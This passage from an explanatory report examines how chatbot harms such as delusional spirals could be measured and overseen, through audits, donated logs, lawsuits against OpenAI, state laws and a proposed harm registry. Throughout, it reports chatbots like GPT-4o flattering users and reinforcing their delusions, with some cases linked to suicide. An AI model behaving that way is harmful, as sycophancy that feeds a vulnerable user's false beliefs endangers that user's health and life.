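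An auditor could check the estimate without publishing anyone's chats. Clinicians could measure precision to within about five percentage points by reading 400 randomly chosen flagged conversations on the company's premises. To look for missed cases, the auditor could run the classifier on transcripts donated by people who had been through a delusional spiral. This would probably overstate the share of cases the classifier catches, because someone had already recognised those spirals, but it would be better than having no figure. Georgetown Law wants government agencies to conduct such audits or at least be able to review them.

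### Logs that users hand over

The largest known collection of such logs outside the companies belongs to the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that supplied some of the Stanford participants. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that the project had gathered almost 450 stories from 31 countries by June 2026. Etienne Brisson, who founded it after his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient, estimates that only about 5% of the conversations began with someone seeking therapy. People choose whether to submit their stories, so this share may not be typical. If it is, a developer that monitored only users who came for emotional support would miss most spirals.

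Outsiders can sometimes check donated logs against events. Journalists had investigated what happened to some participants before referring them to Moore and colleagues, and their reporting matched the logs. Yang and colleagues' interviews with many of the same people also matched the logs.

Donated logs are most useful for disproving a general claim. For example, the Stanford researchers found sycophancy and delusions in the 11.8% of chats that used GPT-5, which contradicts the claim that replacing GPT-4o would end the problem. They had too little data to say whether GPT-5 was better or worse than GPT-4o, and for nine participants they couldn't tell which model had written the replies.

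Other researchers can't fully check the Stanford results either. Moore and colleagues published their definitions and software but are not releasing the full logs, because they promised to protect the participants. They also received a gift from OpenAI, and computing credits from OpenAI and Google. Their findings are unfavorable to OpenAI, so this support doesn't seem to have biased them, but it does show how much outside researchers depend on the companies they study.

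A donated log also doesn't show what the developer knew or did. Allan Brooks's log contains what ChatGPT wrote to him, but not whether a classifier flagged him or whether anyone at OpenAI looked at his conversations. European users have a legal right to a copy of their personal data, which should include any label attached to their account. A few hundred such requests from people who had been through a delusional spiral would be an inexpensive way to test whether companies had noticed them.

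### Lawsuits

Brooks may instead find out through his lawsuit against OpenAI, one of the seven filed in California in November 2025. The suits concern six adults and a teenager, four of whom died by suicide. Fortune (2025) reports that the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

If the cases go ahead, each side will have to give the other relevant documents in a stage called discovery. The plaintiffs expect terabytes of data, as well as sworn testimony from OpenAI's staff. They could ask which classifiers were running in May 2025, what the classifiers flagged and who saw the results. Adler couldn't answer any of these questions from Brooks's transcript.

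Progress has been slow. In February 2026, a judge brought all seven suits and five others together before one court, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported this, while Adam Raine's father and a bank suing in another case opposed it. The order paused the cases and barred discovery motions until a new judge took over. In July, plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that the number of suits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Swift expects that the litigation could last years. In August, nine months after the seven suits began, the judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

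A federal court may examine some of the evidence sooner, in a lawsuit against OpenAI by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the judge let the case continue because he doubted that the state cases would resolve it.

The public may never see much of what OpenAI hands over, because companies usually ask courts to keep internal documents confidential, and a settlement can end a case before trial. Lawyers also choose the excerpts that help their clients. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI blames Adam Raine's death partly on his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. His parents quote the chatbot's worst replies. A judge or jury would need the whole log. OpenAI's own flags would matter too, because if its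 software had repeatedly warned that he was in danger, his use of ChatGPT would be hard to call unforeseeable.

This gives a company a reason not to monitor conversations for delusion, since any flag it ignores can later help a plaintiff, and without a monitor it has no flags to hand over. But not monitoring also carries legal risk, because a plaintiff can argue that a careful company would have checked. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to avoid monitoring by requiring every large developer to do it.

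The suits by state governments deal more directly with whether OpenAI's public statements are true. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge in the eight state suits of October 2026 is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June. To decide the eight states' charge, a court would have to compare what the company told the public with what it knew.

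Oregon followed with its own lawsuit in November, seeking at least $2 billion. Much of the evidence described in Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) was already public, including the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests and Altman's remark that some young people rely on ChatGPT too much. The state based its figure on how many Oregon children use ChatGPT or have access to it, not on how many were harmed. That may be a legal choice, but nobody outside OpenAI could have supplied the number of children harmed.

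### Regulators and reporting laws

A regulator can demand information without waiting for a lawsuit. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. But the FTC generally keeps commercially sensitive answers confidential and decides whether to publish a report. The order also focuses on minors, so it mostly leaves out adults like Brooks, who was 47.

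The 42 attorneys general who wrote to chatbot developers in December 2025 had broader concerns, including "sycophantic and delusional outputs." They asked companies to let outside auditors test models before release and publish the results without needing the company's permission. This would address many of Georgetown Law's complaints. But the letter isn't binding, and testing a model before release can't show how many users are in trouble afterwards.

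California and New York have laws on companion chatbots. As enacted, they require the following:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| What the operator must have a procedure for | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm |
| What the user must receive | A referral to a crisis service | A referral to a crisis service |
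| Regular reports to the state | Yearly, from July 2027 | None |
| Duty to detect delusion or dependence | None | None |

The reports California requires go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which has to publish the data. Companies must describe their procedures and give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. They don't have to say how many users they had, how many of them needed a referral or how many they missed. The referral count, like OpenAI's count of the hotline resources that teenagers saw, can rise without the chatbot getting better at recognising people in crisis. It would be more useful if companies also reported their total users and had someone check a random sample of conversations for missed cases.

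Mills Rodrigo reports that Washington and Oregon also passed laws in 2026 requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI, with stricter rules for users who seem to be minors. Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee have banned AI systems designed for mental health treatment, but those bans don't cover general chatbots like ChatGPT. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who worked on the study of the 19 logs and testified in favour of Washington's law, wants companies to share more data so that lawmakers can make better-informed decisions.

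Reminding someone in a delusional spiral that the chatbot is an AI may do little to help. Many of the Stanford participants knew they were talking to an AI and believed it was conscious.

### A shared record of harm

In August 2025, Psychiatric Times complained that chatbot companies do not "carefully surveil or transparently report adverse consequences." Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm through secure data stores. They also want companies to publish their safety experiments in peer-reviewed journals, whatever the results.

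Medicine has had something similar for decades. In the United States, drug makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days of learning of them, and doctors and patients can also report reactions. A report doesn't prove the drug caused the reaction, but when similar reports accumulate, the FDA can investigate a danger too rare to show up in trials.

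Analysts look for such dangers by comparing the mix of reports about different drugs. They could do the same for chatbots:

ratio = (share of reports about one model that mention delusions) ÷ (share of reports about other models that mention delusions)

Suppose 60 of 200 reports about one model mention delusions, compared with 40 of 400 reports about all the others. The share is three times as high for that model (30% against 10%), which would justify a closer look at it. This calculation doesn't require knowing how many people use each model. But it can mislead, because a well-known news story about delusions and ChatGPT would prompt more people to report delusions involving ChatGPT.

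Reports can't give a rate without the number of users. An app with ten reports and a million users has 20 times as many reports per user as an app with 400 reports and 800 million users. Existing counts of chatbot harm have this problem. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* mentions seven complaints to the FTC about chatbots causing or worsening delusions and paranoia, while reporters at The New York Times found nearly 50 mental health crises and the Human Line Project has almost 450 stories. The totals differ mainly because the three sources collected cases differently.

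Knowing the number of users is not enough either, because most people who come to harm presumably never report it:

reports = users × share harmed × share of those harmed who report it

The Human Line Project's 450 stories would represent 4,500 harmed people if one in ten contacted the project, but 450,000 if only one in 1,000 did. The estimated rate of harm could therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 even if every company published its exact number of users.

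A store of case reports run with developers' help could track exposure more precisely than drug reporting does. Drug makers rarely know exactly when a patient took each pill, while a chatbot developer knows which model someone used, for how many hours and on which nights. The developer could report cases per million hours of use for each model. But it usually doesn't know the outcome, such as whether the user recovered, lost a job or went to hospital. Doctors often know the outcome but haven't seen the chats. The most informative records would come from patients who agreed to let a doctor and a developer combine what they know.

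Privacy is a bigger obstacle to reporting chatbot harms than to reporting drug reactions. A useful drug report can contain just the patient's age and sex, the dose and the reaction. In a delusional spiral, the main evidence is the conversation, and readers can often identify the person from it even without a name. Data-protection law would also restrict what a company could share about European users' health without their consent. Law360 describes a class action over outside firms reading ChatGPT conversations, which suggests that American users may object to sharing as well.

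Companies could share a short form for each case, covering the model, the length of the episode, the hours of use, the patterns a classifier found, what staff did and the outcome, if known. Approved researchers could read the conversation in a secure room if the user agreed. From the forms alone, researchers could learn, for instance, that most episodes with one model followed several nights of continuous use. They could not tell whether a user who seemed delusional was writing a novel, so someone would still have to check a sample of the conversations.

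The company would also decide which conversations counted as cases. A careless developer might report almost none and look safer than one that searched carefully and reported many. To make the figures comparable, regulators could require every large developer to run the same public classifier on a random sample of accounts each month, and have an auditor read some of the conversations the classifier flags and some it doesn't.
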